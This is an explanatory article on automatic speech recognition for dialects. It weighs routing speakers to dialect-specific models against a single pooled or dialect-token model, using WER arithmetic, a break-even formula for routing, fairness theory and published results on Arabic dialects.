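# Speech recognition by dialect: routing speakers to local models or serving everyone with one general model

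## Speech recognition, dialects and three ways to serve them

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is the conversion of spoken words into written text by a computer. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count it among the earliest goals of computer language processing, and people now use it in dictation software, voice assistants, captions and car controls. It works better for some speakers than for others, partly because of dialect. A dialect is a variety of a language with some words, grammar and sounds of its own, whereas an accent differs only in sound. Blaschke, Winkler and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation*, tested the recogniser Whisper large-v3 on children's stories that professional speakers had recorded for Bavarian radio. Whisper's error rate was 9% on the stories in Standard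 German and 31% on those in the region's dialects.

One approach is to identify the speaker's dialect and send the audio to a recogniser built for that dialect. A second is to use one recogniser for everybody. A third, between these two, is to use a single recogniser that also takes the speaker's dialect as input.

### How a recogniser learns

Developers train a recogniser on audio recordings paired with their transcripts. The program produces a text from each recording, a formula scores how far that text differs from the transcript, and the training procedure adjusts the program's weights (the numbers, often hundreds of millions of them, that determine its output) to improve the score. Nobody writes pronunciation rules for the program, so if few of the recordings contain a given way of saying "water", the weights will reflect it poorly.

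*Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) surveys the designs in current use. In a common one, an encoder turns the sound into a sequence of numerical summaries, and a decoder then produces the text piece by piece, basing each piece on both the audio and the text so far. The decoder therefore also learns which words tend to follow which. This helps when the sound is unclear, but it also makes the decoder tend to transcribe unusual speech as more usual text. In the Bavarian test, the Whisper models, which have such a decoder, nearly always produced something closer to the Standard German version of a sentence than to a transcript of the dialect. Models without such a decoder stayed closer to the dialect, at least when compared letter by letter.

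Training usually has two stages. In pre-training, a model learns from a large, general body of speech. In fine-tuning, developers continue the training on a smaller set that resembles the intended use, such as recordings of one dialect. Pre-training can greatly reduce the amount of transcribed speech a model needs. Tabrej and colleagues cite wav2vec 2.0, which was pre-trained on 53,000 hours of audio without transcripts and then needed as little as ten minutes of transcribed speech to reach the best results of its day on a test of English audiobooks.

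Most dialect experiments start from Whisper, a model OpenAI released in 2022. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) gathered 680,000 hours of audio with matching text from the internet, including 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English. They cut the audio into 30-second pieces and trained an encoder and decoder on them. The decoder first outputs a token, or special symbol, for the language, then one for the task (transcribe or translate), and then the text. All German dialects share the same language token.

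A general-purpose model is one broad recogniser, usually multilingual, offered to all speakers. Whisper is the standard example. Its breadth helps people whose speech is far from the audiobook norm. Radford and colleagues compared it with a version of wav2vec 2.0 that had the same 2.7% error rate on audiobooks. On interviews with African American speakers, wav2vec 2.0 had an error rate of 35.6% and Whisper 16.2%. Whisper's error rate was still higher than on audiobooks partly because conversation is harder to recognise than reading aloud. Radford and colleagues also estimated that, across languages, the error rate halves for every sixteen-fold increase in a language's training data. That rate may not hold for dialects, because a model can also learn from related dialects with more recordings, but it gives a sense of how much data an improvement can take.

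### Word error rate and two ways to average it

The usual measure is the word error rate (WER). Software lines up the recogniser's output with a human transcript, the reference, and counts the words that are wrong (S), missing (D) and added (I). With N words in the reference,

WER = (S + D + I) / N.

If a speaker says "the bus to the market leaves at ten past eight" and the model outputs "the bus to market leaves at ten past the late", the model has dropped one "the", added another, and replaced "eight" with "late". Three errors in a ten-word sentence give a WER of 30%. WER can exceed 100% because added words count as errors, for example when a model gets stuck in a loop and repeats itself. The character error rate is calculated the same way, but with letters or written characters instead of words.

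A test with several dialects can average the WER over all words or over dialects, with each dialect counting equally. Suppose 9,000 words come from speakers of dialect A and 1,000 from speakers of dialect B, and the recogniser has a WER of 10% on A and 40% on B. It makes 900 + 400 = 1,300 errors in 10,000 words, so the overall WER is 13%, while the dialect average is 25%. If a change to the model improves A to 9% and worsens B to 45%, the overall WER falls to 12.6% but the dialect average rises to 27%. A company that tracks only the overall WER would release this change.

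When all dialects are weighted equally, a handful of recordings from one weak dialect can move the result. *Itgan at NADI 2026 shared task* (Almajai, 2026) describes an entry to a contest on Arabic from eight countries, scored by dialect average. Capping the length of runaway outputs affected only about 12 of 10,808 utterances but lowered the average WER by one percentage point, because the runaways clustered in the country with the highest error rate. *Summary of the ChinaVoices Challenge 2026* (2026), on a contest for Chinese dialects, gives both kinds of figure. Neither kind shows how the worst-served dialect fares, which requires looking at each dialect's own error rate.

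### Why a rare dialect comes out worse

The common explanation for recognition errors on a dialect is that it is rare in the training data, and some dialects are extremely rare. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) cites counts that put African American English at between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open text collections of the kind used to train language models. The errors are not evenly spread, however, and are concentrated where the dialect differs from most of the model's training data.

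Blaschke and colleagues analysed part of their Bavarian material word by word. Whisper got 10% of words wrong when the dialect and Standard German used the identical word, 20% when the pronunciation or word form differed, and 63% when the dialect used a different word. But different words made up only 2% of the total, compared with 47% for words that differed in pronunciation or form, so the latter accounted for several times as many errors. Errors in English have a similar mix of sources. Serditova, Tang and Steffens (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition Biases in Newcastle English*, traced errors to local sounds, words and grammar, and looked closely at two regional pronouns, "yous" (you, plural) and "wor" (our). For Arabic, *Bulbul* (2026) lists confusions between similar consonants and distortions of rare dialect words in the output of a large multilingual model.

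Grammatical differences can raise error rates more than their frequency suggests. Mojarad and Tang tested five recognisers on 10,036 utterances by 223 African American speakers, comparing the effects of a dropped "is" or "are", as in "she happy", and a reduced final consonant, as in "tes'" for "test". In utterances with only the grammatical feature, the dropped verb was associated with a WER 9.7 to 13.6 points higher. A reduced consonant raised WER by about 3 points at most, and for most of the recognisers the effect vanished in stricter analyses. The difference makes sense because a missing verb changes the structure of the sentence, while a reduced consonant affects a single word. A recogniser that supplies the missing "is" also makes an error, since the speaker never said it.

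The consonant result calls for some caution because Mojarad and Tang used alignment software to decide which consonants were reduced, and it agreed with one human annotator on 64% of cases and with the other on only 41%. Labels that noisy would hide part of a real effect. The recognisers were also small or old, and included the smallest English Whisper model. Still, within two model families, the larger or better-trained version made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the penalty for either feature. This suggests that improving a recogniser overall and improving it for a particular dialect are partly separate problems.

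### Dialects without a standard spelling

*Unsupervised Language agnostic WER Standardization* (2023) points out that WER assumes one standard way to write each word. Many dialects have no such standard. Speakers of Egyptian Arabic, for instance, write "I told him" in at least four ways, joining or separating the words and including or omitting a vowel. If a recogniser produces one of these and the reference has another, WER counts an error that no reader would notice.

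In the classic measurement, *WERd* (2017), Ali, Nakov and colleagues had five native speakers transcribe the same two hours of Egyptian broadcasts, spelling as they saw fit. Even after routine clean-up, most pairs of transcripts differed by about 15%. A recogniser of the time had a WER of 43% to 49% against any single transcript, and of 25.3% when a match with any of the five counted as correct. Spelling doesn't explain all of that drop, since some transcribers left out filler words and some wrote foreign names in Latin letters.

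Almajai recently examined 3,152 utterances from more than fifteen Arabic varieties. After the usual merging of interchangeable letters, 844 words still appeared in more than one spelling, and these made up 21.9% of all the words in the set. Merging the variants in both the model's output and the reference transcripts cut the WER of an unadapted Whisper model from 62.2% to 57.2%, so roughly five points of the measured error came from spelling differences that no model could have avoided.

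This matters for any comparison between recognisers, because fine-tuning also trains a model to follow the transcribers' habits. On a set of Tunisian recordings, Almajai's fine-tuned system matched the organisers' treatment of the hamza (a sign that Arabic writers place differently or omit) so closely that ignoring it changed the WER by only 0.27 points. Simplifying the hamza in a fine-tuned model's output but not in the reference raised the WER from 17.19% to 26.98%. A model not trained on those transcripts may therefore lose points for spelling even when it recognises every word correctly.

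### Three designs

With **one model for all**, every speaker's audio goes to the same recogniser. This may be a general-purpose model used as is, or a pooled model trained on data from several dialects together. Developers have only one system to maintain, and nobody has to label the speaker's dialect. The model can draw on several dialects to learn what they share, but it has to compromise where they conflict.

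**Specialists with a router** are recognisers each trained or fine-tuned for one dialect, with a router that sends each utterance to the specialist matching its dialect label. The label can come from a dialect identifier, which is a classifier that guesses the dialect from the audio, or from a preference the speaker states, such as a choice in a settings menu. It can also come from the phone's location, although the speaker may have learned to talk elsewhere. A wrong label sends the utterance to a recogniser built for another dialect, so routing is worthwhile only if labels are right often enough for the benefit to outweigh the harm from wrong ones.

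**One model with a dialect token.** This approach extends Whisper's language token to dialects. *GigaSpeech 3* (Liu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) placed a dialect token before each transcript in the training data, so its Arabic model learned to predict the dialect before the words. When the model is in use, an operator can supply the token or let the model predict it. A wrong token does harm here too, but the speaker still uses a model trained on every dialect.

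With enough speech, developers can train a specialist model from scratch, as Liu and colleagues did for five Arabic dialects with 4,361 to 11,461 hours of machine-transcribed audio each. With less, they can copy a pre-trained model and fine-tune all its weights, but this produces a full-sized model for each dialect. Training an adapter uses fewer resources, because it adds a small set of weights that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed.

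The common kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A typical weight matrix W in the large Whisper model has 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, about 1.6 million numbers. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA,

where B is 1,280 by r, A is r by 1,280, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the change. With r = 32, which Almajai used, B and A hold about 82,000 numbers between them. Across the whole model the trainable part came to 57.7 million weights, or 3.6%. An operator can then keep one large model and swap small adapters in and out.

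The starting point matters as much as the method. Almajai had only 1,600 training utterances per country. For Mauritanian Arabic, a new adapter trained only on the Mauritanian utterances had a word error rate of 80.1%, worse than the 76.2% of an adapter trained on all eight countries. Training the eight-country adapter further on the Mauritanian data lowered the error rate to 73.3%. For a dialect with little training data, a good specialist model may be a pooled model trained further on that dialect.

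### What to compare with what

On the same eight-country data, the organisers' baseline, an existing model not trained on the contest's audio, had a dialect-average WER of 80%, while Almajai's pooled adapter reached 57.6%. Comparing a specialist model with the baseline would therefore credit specialisation with more than twenty points that a single shared model also gains from exposure to the noisy audio, the dialects and the transcribers' spelling. Comparison with a general-purpose model is useful to a buyer choosing between an existing service and a custom system, but testing whether splitting speakers up helps requires comparison with a pooled model trained on the same data.

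Liu and colleagues tested all three designs on the same recordings of Algerian, Egyptian, Iraqi, Saudi and Syrian Arabic.

| System | Dialect label in use | Dialect-average WER |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | none | 48.95% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the best general-purpose system | none | 28.62% |
| One model with a dialect token | predicted by the model | 25.51% |
| Five specialists | true dialect | 23.86% |
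| One model with a dialect token | true dialect | 23.62% |

The specialists beat Whisper by 25 points and the best general-purpose system by fewer than five. They do no better than a single model that also receives the true dialect. The last two rows are too close to rank, because the systems differ in vocabulary and training data, and two of the specialists had extra rounds of refinement. The table also omits the same single model without a dialect token, which would be needed to measure the token's value. The two token rows can be compared directly because only the source of the label changes, and they show that the model's own mistakes about dialect make its results 1.9 points worse. The equivalent test for specialists compares known-label routing, which uses the true dialect, with predicted-label routing, which uses the identifier's guess.

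## Theory: when routing should beat one model

The accuracy a dialect identifier needs for routing to beat one general model depends on how much the right local model reduces errors compared with how much a wrong one increases them. That ratio can differ a great deal between dialects.

### The break-even formula

Take the speakers of one dialect, and let a be the share of their utterances that the identifier labels correctly. On those utterances they get their own specialist and save the matched gain g, the number of WER points by which it beats the pooled model. On the rest they get another dialect's specialist and lose the mismatch cost c, again in points compared with the pooled model. The expected saving is

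saving = a·g − (1 − a)·c,

which is positive only if

a > c / (g + c).

If the right local model helps a speaker as much as the wrong one hurts, compared with the general model, routing is better overall only when the dialect identifier is right more than half the time. If the wrong model hurts four times as much as the right one helps, the identifier has to be right more than 80% of the time.

Here is an example with invented numbers (a later section gives measured gains and losses for Arabic dialects). The matched gain is 3 points for dialect A and 0.5 for dialect B, and a wrong specialist raises WER by 2 points for either group. The break-even accuracy is 2/5 = 40% for A and 2/2.5 = 80% for B. If the identifier is 70% accurate on both, routing lowers A's WER by 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.5 points but raises B's by 0.25 points (0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.25). The dialect-average WER improves by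 0.625 points, even though B's speakers would have been better off without routing.

The accuracy in the formula is the identifier's accuracy on that dialect. If 90% of a test set comes from A, an identifier that labels everything "A" scores 90% on the whole set but 0% on B, so every speaker of B loses 2 points.

### Falling back on the pooled model

Most identifiers output a probability for each dialect along with their best guess, so an operator can apply the same arithmetic to each utterance. If the guess is right with probability p, routing gains p·g − (1 − p)·c on average. The audio should go to the specialist when p is above c/(g + c) and to the pooled model otherwise. In the example, routing on a guess of "A" with 60% confidence gains 1 point on average. Routing on a guess of "B" with the same confidence loses half a point on average, so the pooled model should handle that utterance.

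With many dialects, the harm from a routing error also depends on which dialect the identifier mistakes for which. Let s(j,k) be the number of points by which specialist k lowers the error rate for a speaker of dialect j, compared with the pooled model. This number is usually negative when j and k differ. For each specialist, the operator multiplies each s(j,k) by the probability that the speaker has dialect j and adds up the results. The operator then picks the specialist with the highest total, or uses the pooled model if no total is above zero.

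This rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 80% of the guesses made with 80% confidence should be right. Even then, it protects the average speaker who receives a given guess, but not necessarily each dialect. Suppose the identifier labels 1,000 utterances "A" with 90% confidence, and 900 of them are from A. The other 100 are from B and lose 2 points each. If B has only 200 utterances in total, and the identifier labels the other 100 correctly and confidently so that they gain 0.5 points each, B's average change is (100 × 0.5 − 100 × 2)/200 = −0.75 points, even though the operator followed the rule exactly. To catch and correct this, the operator has to score the whole pipeline on recordings whose true dialect is known, and then require more confidence before sending anyone to A's specialist.

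### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses average gains and costs, as if the identifier's mistakes fell at random. They may instead fall on utterances that are already hard to transcribe, because noise hides the cues to a dialect along with the words. A more exact version is

saving = a·g(right) − (1 − a)·c(wrong),

where g(right) is the average gain on the utterances the identifier labels correctly and c(wrong) is the average cost on those it gets wrong. If c(wrong) for dialect A is 6 points instead of 2, the saving at 70% accuracy drops from 1.5 points to 0.3, and the break-even accuracy rises from 40% to 67%.

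The error could also go the other way. An identifier may mostly confuse people whose speech lies between two dialects, and the neighbouring specialist may suit them well enough. A wrong specialist may also beat the pooled model, which makes c negative. Multiplying separately measured averages can't show which of these cases holds, so developers have to run the real identifier and count the errors in the final transcripts.

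Routing has several other drawbacks that WER does not measure. A router adds delay, and each specialist needs storage, testing and updates. Some people switch dialects mid-sentence, so no single label is right.

### More data or better-matched data

The matched gain is the result of a trade-off. A pooled model learns from more recordings, while a specialist learns from recordings that are closer to the speech it will meet. Roughly,

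g = (what the pooled model loses through mismatch) − (what the specialist loses through having less data).

The first term should grow with the dialect's distance from the rest of the pool, and the second should shrink as the dialect's own data grows. A distant dialect with plenty of recordings is the best candidate for a specialist. For a dialect close to the pool with few recordings, g may be negative, and then routing doesn't help even if the dialect is identified perfectly.

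Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, worked out a version of this trade-off for classifiers, programs that assign each case to a category. Their method trains a classifier for one group on that group's n₁ examples plus n₂ examples from other groups, which count with a weight θ between 0 (ignored) and 1 (counted in full). Let Δ be a limit on how much the groups can disagree about the advantage of one classifier over another, and let L = 2·log(2|C|/δ), where |C| is the number of classifiers the method can choose from and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. The classifier's error then exceeds the best possible by at most

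- √(L/n₁) if it ignores the other groups
- √(L/(n₁ + n₂)) + Δ·n₂/(n₁ + n₂) if it counts them in full.

Pooling data across groups reduces the error from having a limited sample but adds error from mismatch between the groups. Once a group's sample size n₁ reaches L/Δ², the best weight for the other groups' data is zero, so the group should have a model trained only on its own data. Below that threshold, the best weight is strictly between 0 and 1. Doubling the disagreement Δ cuts the threshold to a quarter.

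Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, found a similar threshold for data spread over many users or institutions. With m groups of similar size and N examples in total, the excess error of a shared model is at most of the order of 1/N + R², where R measures how far apart the groups' ideal models are. For separate models it is of the order of m/N. Separate models are therefore better once R² exceeds about m/N, or one divided by the number of examples per group. Ten times as much data per group lowers this threshold to a tenth of its value.

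Chen and colleagues also prove that one of these two extremes is always within a constant factor of the best possible method. For speech, that factor can matter more than the theorem. Almajai's best adapter for Mauritanian Arabic was a pooled one trained further on Mauritanian speech, which falls between the extremes. The proof also assumes a bowl-shaped error surface with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have.

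A speaker of a distant dialect probably also loses more when sent to the wrong specialist, so the loss c rises along with the gain g, and the break-even accuracy may hardly change. Distance may help mainly by raising the routing accuracy a, since software should find it easier to recognise a dialect that sounds very different from the others.

### Three tests of equity

"Fairer" can mean at least three things here:

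1. **A smaller gap.** The difference in WER between the best-served and worst-served dialects shrinks.
2. **A better worst-served group.** The highest WER of any dialect falls.
3. **No group made worse.** No dialect has a higher WER than it had with the pooled model.

The two invented dialects show how these can differ. The gains and losses are the same as before, and only the starting error rates and the identifier's accuracy vary.

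| Pooled WER, A and B | Identifier accuracy | Routed WER, A and B | Smaller gap | Better worst-served group | No group worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% and 25% | 70% | 13.5% and 25.25% | no | no | no |
| 15% and 25% | 90% | 12.5% and 24.75% | no | yes | yes |
| 25% and 15% | 70% | 23.5% and 15.25% | yes | yes | no |

The dialect average improves in every row. With the 90% identifier, both dialects gain, but the gap widens from 10 points to 12.25 because A gains more. In the last row, A starts out worse served than B, so routing narrows the gap, though it makes results for B slightly worse.

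The gap is a poor target on its own, because a developer can close it by making the better-served group worse off. Dwork and colleagues analysed a score that adds two groups' error rates with weight 1 − λ and the difference between them with weight λ. At λ = 0.8, error rates of 10% and 20% score 14, while 19% and 20% score 8.6. A developer who minimises the score would therefore raise the first group's error rate without lowering the second's. This can happen whenever λ is above one half. At exactly one half, the score depends only on the worse-served group, which is the second test.

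Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, give an example with two groups whose patterns are opposite. Separate classifiers have an error rate of 33% on each group. A single classifier serves the slightly larger group best and the other as badly as possible, and forcing it to be equally accurate on both gives each an error rate of 50%. They therefore ask whether each group would prefer the model it gets. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, had earlier adapted this idea from economic work on fair division. A later section discusses the philosophical question of whether equality matters in its own right. The second and third tests are more relevant to a speaker who needs a usable transcript.

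### Separate models for each group

The theoretical case for specialist models starts from the limits of a single model. *Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning* (Dwork et al., 2018) describes a feature whose positive value means "yes" in the larger of two groups and "no" in the smaller. A linear classifier, which adds up its inputs with fixed weights, can't do better than chance on both groups, even when group membership is one of the inputs. Knowing the group lets it raise or lower the total for everyone in that group, but the feature has the same weight in both groups.

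Dwork and colleagues define the cost of coupling as the largest possible difference in error, across all data distributions, between the best single classifier and the best set of separate classifiers for each group. For linear classifiers and for decision trees of limited size, the cost is at least one quarter. This is a worst case, so a developer can't use it to estimate the loss for a real pair of dialects. They also point out that a set of separate classifiers is equivalent to one classifier that branches on the group. A large enough recogniser with a dialect token could therefore, in principle, match any set of specialists.

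Training a separate model for each group can also give worse results. In the 2017 version of their paper, Dwork and colleagues tested linear models on dozens of public datasets, using an arbitrary yes-or-no attribute to define the groups. On a number of datasets, separate models trained only on their own group's data did significantly worse than one model that had the group as an input. Adding data from the other group, with less weight, significantly improved the separate models' results on several datasets.

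Ustun and colleagues set two conditions for using separate models. The first, "rationality", requires each group's model to be at least as accurate for that group as the pooled model. The second, "envy-freeness", requires it to be at least as accurate for that group as any other group's model. When dialect labels are known, the first condition means g ≥ 0 and the second means g + c ≥ 0. They prove that separate models meet both conditions with high probability once each group has enough data, and that the amount needed grows with the inverse square of the smallest advantage. In the invented example, confirming B's half-point gain would take 36 times as much data as confirming A's 3-point gain.

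Their procedure splits people into groups only where this seems safe. On five datasets covering income, reoffending and disease, it produced no statistically significant violations of either condition in test data. Training a separate model for every group produced significant violations on three of the datasets. On the income data, the procedure used nine models for 12 groups. No group showed significant harm, but the accuracy gap between groups grew by 1.9 points.

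However, "no significant harm" is a weak assurance for a small group. The test treats the separate model as harmless unless the data shows otherwise, and a few recordings are rarely enough to reveal harm. Ustun and colleagues mention the reverse test, which keeps the pooled model until there is evidence that the separate model improves on it. That seems the better choice for a dialect with little test data.

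Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, studied how often using group information makes medical predictions worse. When they added age and sex to a model for detecting sleep apnea in 1,152 patients, its overall error on the training data fell from 20.4% to 19.4%, but the error rose by 2.8 percentage points for men under 30 and by 2.6 for women over 60. In the most common set-up, accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount for at least one group on four of six datasets. These were single models with group membership as an input, so the closest parallel in speech recognition is a dialect token rather than a set of specialist models.

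They trace such losses partly to models too simple to capture how groups differ, and partly to developers who choose between candidate models by overall accuracy. Separate models removed all the harm on one dataset, but no technique did so on every dataset. A simple remedy is to give each harmed group the generic model, which applies the fallback rule to a whole dialect instead of an utterance. If B's specialist pipeline does worse than the pooled model on test recordings, the operator should stop routing B's speakers.

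### What a router can add to a flexible model

*To Split or Not to Split* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) examines when separate models most help the worse-served group, assuming unlimited data and no restriction on the model. The benefit is largest when the groups' inputs look alike but the correct answers differ. If the correct answers are the same, one model can serve both groups. One model can also serve both if their inputs never overlap, because the input then shows which group's pattern applies.

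Routing speakers by a dialect label predicted from the audio can't beat the best possible single model. A router and its specialists together form one program that turns audio into text, and a sufficiently flexible recogniser with enough data could learn to do the same thing. Separate recognisers are valuable in principle when the same sounds stand for different words in two dialects and nothing else in the recording reveals the dialect, but a dialect identifier that uses the same recording has no extra information. When routing by predicted label beats an actual pooled model, the reason has to be limited data, limited model size or imperfect training.

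Given those limits, this does not prove that routing is useless, but it suggests that some of the gain may disappear as general models improve. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a single model limited to one cut-off on a number line gets at least half the cases wrong for one of two groups. With two cut-offs, it serves both groups almost perfectly, so separate models would add little. An experiment that compares specialists with a small pooled model may therefore be weak evidence about a large one.

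A dialect label provided by the speaker can add information that the recording lacks. It should help most with short commands, which contain few cues to the dialect, and less with a ten-minute dictation.

Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, go further and drop named groups. Their method jointly trains a program that sorts people into groups and a separate classifier for each group. It rewards groupings in which people do better with their own group's classifier than with the pooled one or another group's. They mention speech recognition as a field where a speaker's group may be unknown. A speech version could sort recordings by sound, without anyone having to define the boundaries between dialects. But the guarantee they aim for covers the groups the software creates, so speakers of a particular dialect could be scattered across several groups and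 be worse off on average, as B's speakers were under the fallback rule.

### From yes-or-no predictions to transcripts

Most of these results concern a single yes-or-no prediction, whereas a transcript is a long sequence of words. The definitions still apply with WER in place of the error rate. Average WER can also hide a harmed group, as any average can.

The guarantees carry over less well because most of them assume the system knows each person's group, an assumption Dwork and colleagues themselves call an oversimplification. When the labels are predicted, each specialist must beat the pooled model on its own dialect, and the identifier must also be above the break-even accuracy for that dialect.

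The formulas for the amount of data needed are of no practical use for modern recognisers. Almajai's adapter had 57.7 million trainable weights. At 16 bits per weight and Δ = 0.1, the 2017 paper's threshold implies that a dialect needs about 130 billion examples before other dialects' data should be left out. Yet Liu and colleagues' specialists did well with a few thousand hours of speech each. The formulas also treat examples as independent, but a thousand sentences from one speaker provide much less information about a dialect than one sentence each from a thousand speakers. It probably still holds that small gains take far more data to confirm than large ones.

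### Letting speakers choose

*Participatory Personalization in Classification* (Joren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) presents systems that let people decide whether to report their group. Anyone who declines must get results at least as good as those of a generic model, and people who report must get better results by doing so, on average for their group. The system tells people how much they can expect to gain and removes questions whose answers wouldn't improve accuracy.

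Guessing the group of people who decline to report it violates the first condition. Joren and colleagues define "imputation risk" as the possible harm from a mismatch for the worst-affected group. On one of their six medical datasets, it reached 4.6 points for a standard model.

Their best systems reduced overall error on all six datasets compared with standard personalised models. Most of the improvement came from choosing among several models for each group, rather than from letting groups opt out. For sleep apnea, opting out lowered the error rate from 29.1% to 28.9%, while choosing among models lowered it to 24.1%. The experiments simulated people's choices by assuming that they report their group whenever it helps them, but real users may distrust the question or misjudge the benefit.

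In a speech product, the equivalent is a dialect menu with a "no preference" option that leads to the pooled model. The menu would list a dialect only if its specialist has beaten the pooled model for the people who choose that entry, because some may choose the wrong one. The break-even formula applies to these choices too. If only 70% of B's speakers choose "B" and the rest choose another dialect, B's speakers lose the same quarter of a point as with a 70% accurate identifier.

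Joren and colleagues suggest that speech recognition systems may be able to estimate the gain without relying on groups, because they have many samples from each person. For example, an app could take a few dictations that the user has already corrected, run them through both the pooled model and a specialist, and show which made fewer errors.

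## Experiments where the dialect is known

When the dialect is known, dialect-specific models do better than the general model in some studies and worse in others, and the average difference is usually less than two points. These experiments should show dialect-specific models at their best, because routing by known labels never sends a speaker to the wrong model.

### Arabic dialects with unequal amounts of data

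Djanibekov, Toyin and colleagues (2024), in *Dialectal Coverage And Generalization in Arabic Speech Recognition*, compared specialist models with one pooled model on ten Arabic dialects and on Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), the formal variety of news and official speech. Both designs started from ArTST, a model pre-trained only on Arabic. They fine-tuned each specialist first on MGB2, about 1,000 hours of broadcasts mostly in MSA, and then on one variety. They trained the pooled model on 12 varieties together, about 1,500 hours in all.

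They trained one version of the pooled model without dialect labels and another with a dialect token before each transcript. When they tested the version with tokens, they either supplied the token from the dataset's label or let the model infer it. The table gives the WER in percent. The "MGB2 only" and "QASR only" models had no dialect fine-tuning. QASR contains 2,000 hours of Al Jazeera broadcasts, with more dialect speech than MGB2.

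| Variety | Hours | MGB2 only | QASR only | Specialist | Pooled, no token | Pooled, token supplied | Pooled, token inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 612 | 21.09 | 16.78 | 15.34 | 11.59 | 12.66 | 12.09 |
| Saudi | 452 | 58.72 | 43.41 | 27.33 | 29.41 | 30.56 | 29.94 |
| Syrian | 211 | 18.37 | 16.20 | 17.42 | 19.20 | 22.41 | 20.30 |
| Egyptian | 175 | 47.17 | 38.78 | 36.43 | 45.17 | 61.06 | 46.79 |
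| Jordanian | 42 | 34.97 | 25.42 | 21.08 | 19.63 | 21.49 | 20.11 |
| Lebanese | 25 | 42.66 | 40.51 | 28.05 | 28.22 | 29.43 | 26.89 |
| Iraqi | 17 | 48.03 | 40.27 | 36.10 | 29.33 | 31.75 | 30.83 |
| Tunisian | 12 | 46.67 | 45.93 | 26.67 | 37.23 | 28.47 | 27.74 |
| Moroccan | 9 | 66.87 | 55.42 | 56.63 | 57.49 | 53.89 | 49.10 |
| Palestinian | 6 | 73.53 | 45.59 | 53.53 | 46.22 | 43.90 | 44.48 |
| Kuwaiti | 4 | 52.02 | 45.09 | 46.24 | 35.43 | 39.43 | 37.71 |
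| Average | | 46.37 | 37.58 | 33.17 | 32.63 | 34.09 | 31.45 |

Djanibekov and colleagues conclude that joint training helps dialects with little data and may not be the best choice for dialects with a lot. The results in the table broadly fit this. Compared with the pooled model without a token, the Kuwaiti, Palestinian and Iraqi specialists do 7 to 11 points worse, while the Saudi and Egyptian ones do 2 and 9 points better. Tunisian is an exception, because its specialist had only 12 hours of speech but does more than 10 points better.

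There is little evidence for either half of that conclusion. The test sets for the small dialects seem to be tiny. Every Tunisian error rate in the table works out to a whole number of errors in 135 or 137 words, and every Kuwaiti rate to a whole number in 173 or 175. If those are the real sizes, the Tunisian specialist made about 15 fewer errors than the pooled model, and supplying the Tunisian token instead of inferring it changed the count by one error.

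For the large dialects, the Syrian result is not evidence, because the researchers inspected the Syrian test recordings and found that they are in MSA. The Egyptian result is also odd. The pooled model was trained on 175 hours of Egyptian speech, but it beats the MGB2-only model by just 2 points and loses to the QASR-only model by 6. Something may have gone wrong with Egyptian in the pooled training, in which case the specialist's 9-point lead overstates the value of specialising. The remaining evidence from the large dialects is the 2-point difference for Saudi.

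The averages are also inconclusive, because another table in the same paper lists lower error rates for three of the specialists: 18.52% for Tunisian, 49.40% for Moroccan and 34.64% for Iraqi. With those figures, the specialists' average would be 31.6%, which is a point lower than that of the pooled model without a token instead of half a point higher.

### When the correct label doesn't help

Supplying the dialect token made the pooled model worse on average than letting it infer the token, even though a correct label should add information. Djanibekov and colleagues suspect the labels are the cause. The labels stand for whole countries, and many recordings labelled Saudi or Syrian are in MSA, so the model may have learned speech patterns that don't match them. The Egyptian result again has a large effect on the average. Without it, supplying the token gives the same average as using no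 token (31.4%), though inferring it still does better (29.9%). In the Arabic model that Liu and colleagues built later, supplying the token helped.

A correct label can also lead to the wrong specialist. Djanibekov and colleagues tested every specialist on every dialect, and the Saudi one had a WER of 26.6% on Kuwaiti speech, compared with 46.2% for the Kuwaiti specialist and 35.4% for the pooled model. It also beat the Palestinian specialist on Palestinian speech, 48.5% to 53.5%. The Saudi specialist was trained on by far the most dialect data, which came from a large area with many local varieties. In the terms of Ustun and colleagues, the Kuwaiti group would envy the Saudi group its model. An operator with these results should send Kuwaiti speakers to the Saudi specialist.

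The same cross-tests give real numbers for the break-even formula, if one assumes that an identifier's mistakes fall evenly on the ten other dialect specialists:

- **Saudi.** The right specialist saves 2.1 points compared with the pooled model without a token, and a wrong one costs 20.8 on average. The identifier has to be right 91% of the time.
- **Lebanese.** The gain is only 0.2 points and the cost is 15, so the threshold is 99%.
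- **Tunisian.** Gain and cost are both about 10.5 points, and the threshold is 50%.
- **Egyptian.** The average wrong specialist beats the pooled model by 1.5 points, so any identifier would do. This is another sign that the pooled model is unusually weak on Egyptian.

Djanibekov and colleagues left the Algerian, Sudanese and Yemeni dialects out of the fine-tuning data to test how well recognition works for speakers whose dialect has no specialist model.

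| System (WER in %) | Algerian | Sudanese | Yemeni |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGB2 only | 70.82 | 69.31 | 39.45 |
| QASR only | 51.72 | 46.64 | 34.78 |
| Pooled, no token | 45.20 | 40.69 | 33.08 |
| Pooled, token inferred | 47.12 | 40.15 | 31.84 |
| Best specialist | 50.21 (Saudi) | 40.89 (Saudi) | 30.68 (Tunisian) |
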